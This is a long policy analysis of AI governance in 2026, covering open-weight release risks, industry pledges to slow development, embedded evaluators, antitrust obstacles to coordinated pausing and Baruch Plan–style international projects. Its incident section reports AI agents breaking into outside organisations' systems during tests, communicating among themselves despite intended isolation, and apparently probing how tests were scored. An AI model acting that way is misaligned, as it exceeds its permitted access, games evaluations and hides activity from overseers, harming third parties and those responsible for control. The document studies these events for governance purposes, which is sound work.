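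Developers often defend a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of models already available. A model that only repeats what people can already download adds little. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small additions accumulate. Ten releases that each raised the total danger by 3% would together raise it by 34%. The test also favours the least cautious company, because once it has published a dangerous model, every similar release looks harmless. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers withhold open models at a lower level of dangerous ability than closed ones, and review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

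### Stronger defences or fewer holders

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They think the worst dangers come from people who use it for their own ends, including to concentrate wealth and power. They therefore oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it or bans on open weights.

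Supporters of open-weight models argue that knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread, and that as training gets cheaper, governments would need ever harsher measures to contain it. If those measures worked, they argue, a few companies would supply everyone, and an attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit every product built on that model, as worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. Only those companies' employees would have the access that some safety research requires. A society that relied on keeping capable models scarce would also be unprepared when a thief leaked one or an engineer found a much cheaper way to train one.

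Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. A terrorist with instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances. In cybersecurity, automated tools have been finding software flaws for years on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders made them a routine part of testing.

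The 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calculates that nonproliferation can delay the spread of capability by a few months at most. It accepts that schools, hospitals and power grids are in real danger, and that a short restriction could help if defenders used the time. It suggests that governments have neglected resilience because it requires many agencies and legislators to act together, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a company. This explanation is convincing, but it weakens the paper's case for resilience, because defences that governments are too disorganised to build won't protect anyone when the next open model arrives.

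The argument about shared flaws doesn't clearly favour open models either. Tse and colleagues warn that a large share of applications may rely on a few open models and so have the same weaknesses, and that nobody can make users install a fix.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, makes the opposing case. They argue that a technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put AI that can help make biological weapons in the second category because a pathogen multiplies while scientists are still working on a treatment. Similarly, they include AI that can help attack infrastructure because operators of power grids may leave known flaws unrepaired for years,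 either because they can't interrupt the service or because the software's maker has gone out of business.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider frequently updated software, such as browsers, safer. But Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox suggests that even there, attackers with an open model can exploit the short time between when a fix is published and when users receive it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want few private groups and individuals to hold strong AI, but accept that several states will have it. They want governments to track AI chips and help companies protect model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist. Virologists with a legitimate need could still use dangerous abilities after an identity check. They reject a monopoly on advanced AI because they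 expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems about to achieve one, and they consider it unrealistic to keep models from a superpower's spies.

The proposed ban on virologist models is more practical than the nonproliferation Narayanan and Kapoor criticize, because only a few companies can train leading open models. A few governments could therefore enforce it, provided China was one of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls the risks of open-weight models an "area of mutual interest", because the models cross borders and no single developer can control them. Cheaper training would eventually weaken the ban, but it might last for years if every leading developer complied. By comparison, a restriction on one country's closed models lasts only until a company in another country publishes an equivalent model.

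For cyber abilities, the measured lag supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Developers already publish strong models, so restricting closed ones is useful mainly if defenders act quickly. Biology is harder to judge because it is unclear how far terrorist groups are held back by a lack of knowledge rather than of laboratory skill. A mistaken ban on publication is easier to reverse than a mistaken release, so there is good reason to start with a ban in this one field. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that governments rarely stop at one field, and they fear a permanent expansion of state power over research. They also concede that open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they advise governments to promote such releases cautiously and be ready to change course.

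### A research commons

Konwinski proposes a research commons as a middle course, and rejects "openness at all costs". Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for shared compute, access to the best models and staff, so scientists could work at the frontier without joining a private laboratory. He hopes that having less money than private laboratories would push the commons towards new designs, safety methods and tests that the laboratories overlook.

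His precedent is the internet. Telephone and computer companies had strong incentives to close it, but its designers kept the basic protocols open to anyone, and industries grew on top of them. The comparison works better for innovation than for safety, since a protocol for exchanging data can't help anyone design a virus.

A limited budget may be less of an obstacle to an AI commons than it seems. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a tenth of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. A commons with far less compute than OpenAI might therefore stay within a year of the frontier.

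Konwinski doesn't say who would decide what the commons publishes. If it released the weights of every model it trained, it would add to the risks of open release. Holding back dangerous models would fit his concern about misuse better, but it would make the commons another gatekeeper, though one with many independent scientists inside who could see the evidence and object. The commons would also be another competitor in the race, which in the economic models described earlier helps only if it is more cautious than the others.

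### Power, or only use

Open release protects a country against suddenly losing a model, but only a few companies supply new ones. The strongest open model in Epoch AI's data from May 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, and others near the top came from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American model, scored 140.8. Countries that build on these open models therefore depend on a few mostly Chinese companies for improvements, rather than on American ones. They also can't easily rule out a hidden loyalty in a model, because they have its parameters but not the data it was trained on.

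Groups with equal access to a model can still get unequal power from it, because some can run more copies. If each copy needs eight chips, a ministry with 800 chips can run 100 copies, while a company with a million can run 125,000. A group that wanted to replace soldiers and officials with AI would need copies on the company's scale. Open weights might help the group's opponents detect fraud or defend their networks, but not match the size of its AI workforce.

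Releasing a model's weights spreads oversight only in part. Independent researchers can examine an open model more closely than almost any government can examine a closed one, and what they learn may apply to closed models too. But they gain no right to inspect the stronger models that companies keep to themselves, and they can't stop anyone from misusing open models.

Open weights offer more than the use of a model to those who can train it further. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. Additional training alone more than doubled its performance on tests of exploiting software flaws. A well-funded group elsewhere could start from such a base instead of from scratch, but it would still need skilled engineers, chips and its own version of the training exercises, which Z.ai did not include in the download. Few of the 118 countries outside the main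 AI initiatives have all of these, so open weights would help them most if they pooled their resources.

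## The 2026 agent incidents and the attempt by a few firms to slow down together

People who favour having few developers assume that a handful of companies could agree to slow down if AI became too dangerous. The companies had a chance to do so in the second half of 2026, after some of their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into other organisations' computers. By December they had publicly agreed on many points, but each still decided for itself how fast to develop AI.

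### A pledge that came to depend on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that training had to stop when a model crossed a set level of capability, unless the company was sure the model was safe. On 24 February, the company replaced this rule with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

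Anthropic's stated reason was "a collective action problem". It argues that the total danger depends on every developer, so if a careful one stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this had not yet happened. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

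The new policy still promises a delay in two situations:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clearly leads, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous situation in the race models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that the old pledge was always weaker than it looked, because Anthropic had reserved the right from the start to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

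The condition about competitors is easier to satisfy with few developers. Suppose each competitor independently has an 80% chance of giving convincing evidence of its precautions. The chance that all of them do so is 51% with three competitors, but only 13% with nine. Better inspection could offset this. If it raised each competitor's chance to 95%, the chance that all nine satisfy the condition would be 63%.

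### Agents inside other companies' systems

Between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their cyberattack skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

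METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had thought they were isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their activity seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

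These break-ins were far from catastrophic, but they are good evidence that errors can go uncorrected inside a frontier developer, even when it has every record of what its agents did. The blogger thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to a shared message board during months of training, and that the company detected this only after the attack.

Two leading developers also failed in similar ways within a few months of each other. Companies that hire from the same small pool of specialists and test for the same skills can easily make the same mistake in designing a test. More developers wouldn't necessarily fix this, because newcomers often copy the leaders' methods and could repeat their mistakes. Someone outside the companies who looks at their work differently would help.

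The usual outside tests would not have been enough. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that nobody could have caught the Hugging Face problem by testing the final model, because it arose much earlier in development. The US executive order on voluntary early access doesn't solve this either. Brookings notes that the order gives no purpose for that access beyond deciding whether the order covers the model.

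The government of a country with no frontier developer has even less information. If an agent broke into its health ministry, security staff might find the intrusion but would not have the developer's records, which could be the only proof of whose agent it was. Hugging Face announced its break-in four days before OpenAI traced it. Once a foreign government knew who was responsible, it could demand an explanation, sue or restrict the company's sales, but it could not order an end to tests in California.

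### From an open letter to a White House accord

In July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They were asking for the ability to slow down, which is easier to support than an actual slowdown because nobody has to agree yet on when to use it. According to thezvi, the details of the Hugging Face attack then left many people far more alarmed about what the models could do and about OpenAI's supervision of them.

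Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an actual slowdown on 12 September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, summarises:

1. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's.
2. Democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of AI.
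3. The United States would seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed its direction, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Altman also promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

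Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and gave Meta's delay of its own model as an example of caution, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company that holds back a model by itself has to notice the danger first, and its rivals can use the time to overtake it, which is the problem Anthropic had cited in February.

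On 29 September Zuckerberg and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator would also check the monitoring, and a board committee would receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

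Zuckerberg called this "a significant positive step". He could sign without changing his mind about a slowdown, because the accord does not include one. The accord, as printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", and none of the promised controls limits how fast a company may develop it. That is a serious gap if Gan's race model is roughly right, since mandatory safety spending without a speed limit hardly reduced the risk in that model.

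The United States and China also agreed that month on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a regular dialogue. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the next exchange is due by November. Amodei welcomes the channel as a hotline. It could be very useful if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, because Beijing might otherwise mistake the intrusion for a US government attack. But a hotline doesn't restrict what either country trains.

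### What the companies had done by December

The proposals had advanced unevenly by the start of December.

| Proposal | Progress |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | METR staff began work inside Anthropic in October. OpenAI had promised a similar arrangement. |
| Auditors under the accord | Each company promised to work with one. The accord names no common auditor or testing method. |
| A common pace for the industry | No shared limit. Anthropic delayed its own next model. |
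| Legislation | No new law. Amodei published principles for one on 30 November. |
| Coordination with China | The two governments agreed on a hotline and a dialogue. |

The companies agreed quickly. Altman agreed within hours, the accord took 17 days, and METR was working inside Anthropic 33 days after the essay. The UN's Dialogue first met more than ten months after the resolution that created it. But the companies agreed fastest on the measures that required them to give up the least. Eleven weeks after the essay, there were "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to an article that Ya Libnan reprinted.

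On 30 November several of them called for limits again, within hours of one another. Amodei now wanted Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also proposed a 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a new model to help develop the next one, and a power to block a model's training or use when its abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become. Developers would have to prove their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI.

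These ideas could be compatible, but they are not yet a common position. A company can comply with a waiting period by keeping track of the date, but a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence requires a measure of intelligence that every developer accepts.

Anthropic did slow itself down, moving pretraining for its next frontier model, the longest and most expensive stage of building it, from November to January. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay, says the delay was meant to improve protection against theft of the model and to improve alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety work, and more than 100 others were to follow. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued,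 which recovers some of the lost time, and that Amodei would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

Anthropic plans to keep a new frontier model out of research on its successors for 14 days. Amodei asks Congress to impose a wait four to six times as long on everyone. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more caution a company will accept if its rivals have to accept it too.

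OpenAI also unilaterally paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government sites, the Associated Press reported in late September. Google meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The companies had never agreed to hold back releases, so Google broke no agreement.

### What an embedded evaluator can check

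METR's access to Anthropic is the most substantial result so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They may publish their findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may then tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

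This does much to solve the problem the UN panel described, that outsiders see only the results a developer chooses to share. For example, METR could check whether Anthropic kept a new model out of research for 14 days. It could also look for dangerous behaviour while a model is still in training.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Unlike a bank regulator, METR can only report a dangerous practice, not order the company to stop it. Publicity may embarrass a company into acting, but the arrangement is voluntary and Anthropic could end it. The other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, makes narrower checks and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

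Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise in frontier models and must not own shares in the company they evaluate. Few organisations meet both requirements. METR also investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face, so one nonprofit is already an important source of independent information about two leading developers. If several companies come to rely on METR, its blind spots will weaken oversight of all of them. A small evaluator can cover most of the frontier when there are few developers, but more evaluators with their own methods would make the checks more independent.

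Other promises are harder to verify. Under the accord, each company can choose its own auditor and decide what counts as a pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies will meet regularly to set standards. Until they set them, a pass from one company's auditor will be difficult to compare with a pass from another's.

### The companies and countries left out

All six companies that signed the accord are American, and one, Nvidia, mainly designs chips. Microsoft trains its own models but did not sign, although its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says there is "no path forward without regulation". The French developer Mistral AI, whose executives had joined the G7 leaders' lunch in June, did not sign either. No Chinese developer took part, and no other government signed, although an accident would harm people everywhere.

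China's absence matters most for the pace. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Chinese developers kept going, a six-week delay by all the American companies would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A 90-day wait could use up as much as half, and would recur with each new generation of models. The real loss would be smaller, because companies could keep working during the wait, though without the new model's help.

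Amodei's answer is to lengthen the American lead over China. InfoCom reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from using data centres remotely, and crack down on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. This might allow more time for caution. But the United States would be asking China to cooperate on safety while working to keep it behind, and Beijing has little reason to help if a slowdown preserves an American advantage.

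Supporters of having few developers can fairly say that the list of parties who must agree is still short. An agreement among the American companies and four or five Chinese ones would cover nearly all frontier development. The hardest part would be getting the two governments to agree, and adding small countries to the talks would neither cause nor solve that problem. Small countries have a stronger claim to a share in oversight than to a place in those talks. Their networks are exposed to the same agents, and they could join an incident reporting system without slowing decisions about the pace of development.

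### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Critics also suspect the motives of companies that ask for limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Karpf also objects to letting the industry police itself. When the November essay appeared, Anthropic had been a listed company for 11 days, after raising $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history.

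David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the proposed legislation "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. An audit costing $20 million a year, for example, would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion and 40% at one with sales of $50 million. A law could exempt small developers until their models reached a certain level of ability, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing them unnecessary burdens. But the exemption would have to end at the level where models become dangerous, so a new company trying to reach the frontier would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

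The waiting period could have the opposite effect. As Anthropic applies it, only a model that advances the frontier has to wait. If Congress wrote the rule the same way, a company in second place could use its new model at once while the leader waited, which would narrow the gap between them. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole plan exists to protect Anthropic's position, although stricter export controls would help every American company against Chinese ones.

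A more basic objection is that the leading companies increase the danger they want to limit. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company's good practices spread because job candidates and customers come to expect them from its rivals. He says a leader has more power to raise its rivals' standards, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that a company can set a good example from second place.

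Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than a slowdown, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects even a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A ban that worked would not protect anyone's lead in superintelligence, but a ban in the United States alone would let whoever ignored it get ahead.

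### When slowing down together is illegal

American competition law may forbid the most obvious form of cooperation, an agreement to develop or release fewer models. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and this could be one. Courts examine most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts usually condemn some types *per se*, meaning without considering their possible benefits, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output.

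*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If one developer's model failed, that developer and the others would pause work on similar models while researchers investigated. The paper describes four versions of this scheme, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses how each would fare under the Sherman Act.

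| Version | What developers do | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to pause when a model fails | Considerable, because a court may see a restriction of output |
| Mutual auditor | Each promises the same auditor to pause when any developer's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help their defence |
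| Legal requirement | They pause because the law obliges them to | None |

The versions most likely to keep a group of companies committed therefore carry the most legal risk. Anthropic's six-week delay is legally safe because the company decided on it alone, but for the same reason it does nothing to slow Google. The mutual auditor is the most interesting alternative, because embedded evaluators could eventually fill that role. If METR worked inside every frontier company, it would be well placed to warn them all when one model failed.

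Within about a week of Amodei's September essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and courts have held that competitors who merely watch one another and behave alike have not made one.

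Some kinds of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, share some information about risks. Felstead suggests that Congress extend existing legal protections for joint research and information sharing. An article in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This would reassure the companies, but it would not have prevented the September lawsuit, because consumers and state attorneys general can also bring cases.

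*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A broad exemption would be dangerous, because developers could set a minimum price for their safest models and say they needed the money for safety research. Felstead thinks a court would still treat this as price fixing. Congress could limit an exemption to pauses recommended by an independent evaluator, require the companies to publish the terms, and have the exemption expire after a few years. This would let the companies pause together in an emergency without letting them jointly control the market.

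A law that required every developer to pause would avoid the problem and bind companies that never volunteered. InfoCom reports that Amodei, who welcomed the accord, still thinks one company could endanger the public by breaking a voluntary promise. But such a law would give some official the power to stop a company's work. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the people who would have that power. The June order against Anthropic makes that worry reasonable, and any such law would need the quick independent review that the order lacked.

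## One shared project under many governments: the Baruch Plan and proposals for a joint AI project

Competing companies have to agree on a pace and trust one another to keep to it. Governments could remove the need for such an agreement by replacing the competitors with a single project that many countries own and supervise. The United States proposed this kind of arrangement for nuclear technology in June 1946, ten months after it bombed Hiroshima.

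### The offer of 1946

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up a 12-member Atomic Energy Commission to find ways to keep nuclear technology peaceful. Two months later a group of experts including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer completed the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a plan for the US State Department. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the experts believed inspection alone could not keep national nuclear programmes peaceful. They wanted a UN authority to own the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous activity itself, while countries kept their own civilian research and power stations. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

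Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, presented a revised plan on 14 June. In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he gave two reasons for having a single operator. If only the authority may run dangerous plants, inspectors who find anyone else running one don't have to establish its purpose. The authority also has to lead the world in nuclear research, or it might not recognise misuse.

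Baruch added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

### Who goes first

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would set its own penalties for violations, and the veto would stay. According to a US government history published by OSTI, the United States refused to give up its bombs before adequate controls existed because it was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces and saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe.

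Either order put one side at a serious disadvantage. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned where the Soviet Union kept its uranium and then abandoned the process with little loss. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

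Columbia Journalism School's *1946* summarises a later version of the American plan, in which the Atomic Energy Commission would decide when to move from one stage to the next. In December 1946 the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could therefore expect to lose any vote on whether it was time for the United States to disarm. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

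Baruch and his critics spent much of 1946 arguing over whether a great power could veto punishment for breaking the treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe consider this veto strategically irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, and the other powers could make that threat without a UN vote.

A fairer sequence might not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Joseph Stalin's papers to show that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. But in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The American administration had lost hope in international control by mid-1946 and continued the talks for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

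### The treaty that followed

Governments later settled for less in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities. In return, these countries get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that all parties will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many of them say the five have not kept that promise. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but none of the five has joined it.

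The limited spread of nuclear weapons supports the few-developers view. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was not the only cause, since American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan also gave them less reason to build a bomb. Still, the treaty shows that most countries can accept a rule that lets a few others keep a dangerous technology.

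Advocates of inclusion can point out that the agency's inspectors mainly check countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear-weapon states open only the facilities they choose to offer. The countries with the most dangerous technology are thus the least supervised, and an AI treaty on this model would require inspections of data centres in Brazil but not in California. India, Pakistan and Israel also never joined the nuclear treaty, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s that inspectors missed while visiting its declared sites.

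Campaigners for limits on AI draw practical lessons from 1946. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be in humanity's interest, and that designers of an AI treaty should make giving it up politically easier. The forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* argues that the Soviet atomic test ended the chance for a central authority, and that the world then got a much weaker agency. That is a reason to negotiate before a second country catches up. But the Soviet Union was already determined in 1946 to catch up, and China is close behind the United States in AI.

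### Where the comparison fails

Observers can watch a government dismantle a bomb, but they can't verify that it has deleted every copy of an AI model, because even a model as large as GLM-5.3 would fit on a portable drive. An AI version of Baruch's final stage, in which the leading country hands over what it has, would therefore have to apply to chips and data centres rather than models.

Private ownership is another difference. Governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, so a UN authority would have taken over state factories. A joint AI project would have to buy, hire or close some of the world's most valuable companies. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that nuclear energy had little proven economic value in the 1940s. Handing reactors to the UN in 1946 would have put few people out of business, whereas millions of people already use AI at work.

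Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in how much a country gains from being ahead. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would likewise add little. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may have lasted partly because a country with 200 warheads can deter one with 5,000, and an AI treaty might not have that advantage.

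In 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal experts hoped to supply countries with "denatured" nuclear fuel, which would run a power station but be unusable in a bomb. This turned out to be technically impossible. Refusal training in open-weight models has a similar weakness, because users can often undo it. An AI authority that planned to give every country a safe version of its best model would first need safeguards that users cannot remove.

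### Three designs for a joint project

The mildest proposal is a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that 12 countries founded in 1954. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, richer members pay more, and scientists publish their results. Like CERN, a "CERN for AI" would not need a monopoly on its field, which makes it the easiest of the designs to start. But it would add another frontier developer, and its scientific openness could spread a dangerous model.

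In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a consortium with a worldwide monopoly on training advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from training runs above a limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. The consortium would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. If researchers could not prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

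The suggested limit is outdated, since the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times that much computation to train. A consortium that started now with models like GPT-4 would spend its first years working with less capable models than its members' citizens already have on their own computers.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most detailed design, though Forethought presents it as work in progress and expects many specifics to be wrong. The design borrows from Intelsat, the organisation through which governments built the first global communications satellite network. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would contract one or more existing companies to build AGI, with training runs perhaps three to ten times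 larger than those companies would otherwise attempt.

| | Centre modelled on CERN | MAGIC | "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The centre, which might publish them | The consortium, at one secure site or a few | The organisation, in encrypted parts kept by the nine founders |
| Who votes | Each member state, equally | Not specified | Countries, by share of investment, with 52% for the United States |
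| Who may leave | Any member, after notice | Not specified | No exit clause, but members must agree permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045 |
| Who benefits | Anyone who can use the published research | All signatories, "equitably" | Investors, with 10% of shares reserved for countries that obey the limits |
| What prevents a takeover | Competing laboratories remain | Background checks, sealed networks, separated teams | Divided weights, kill switches, special majorities |

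Hausenloy and colleagues want every country to be able to join, so that all can share the benefits and the ban covers as much of the world as possible. But they admit that inclusion conflicts with security, and suggest that many countries join the ban while only a few take part in the most advanced research. Most members would then give up the right to build frontier AI without seeing what the consortium built. In a related proposal, *Taking control* (2023), MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of powerful AI, though this remains an aspiration without voting rules.

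Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes that a simple majority settle most decisions, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights and how to amend the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes. Forethought reasons that most of the benefit comes from giving other countries influence over a small number of decisions, and that limiting their influence in this way makes the plan more acceptable to Washington and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

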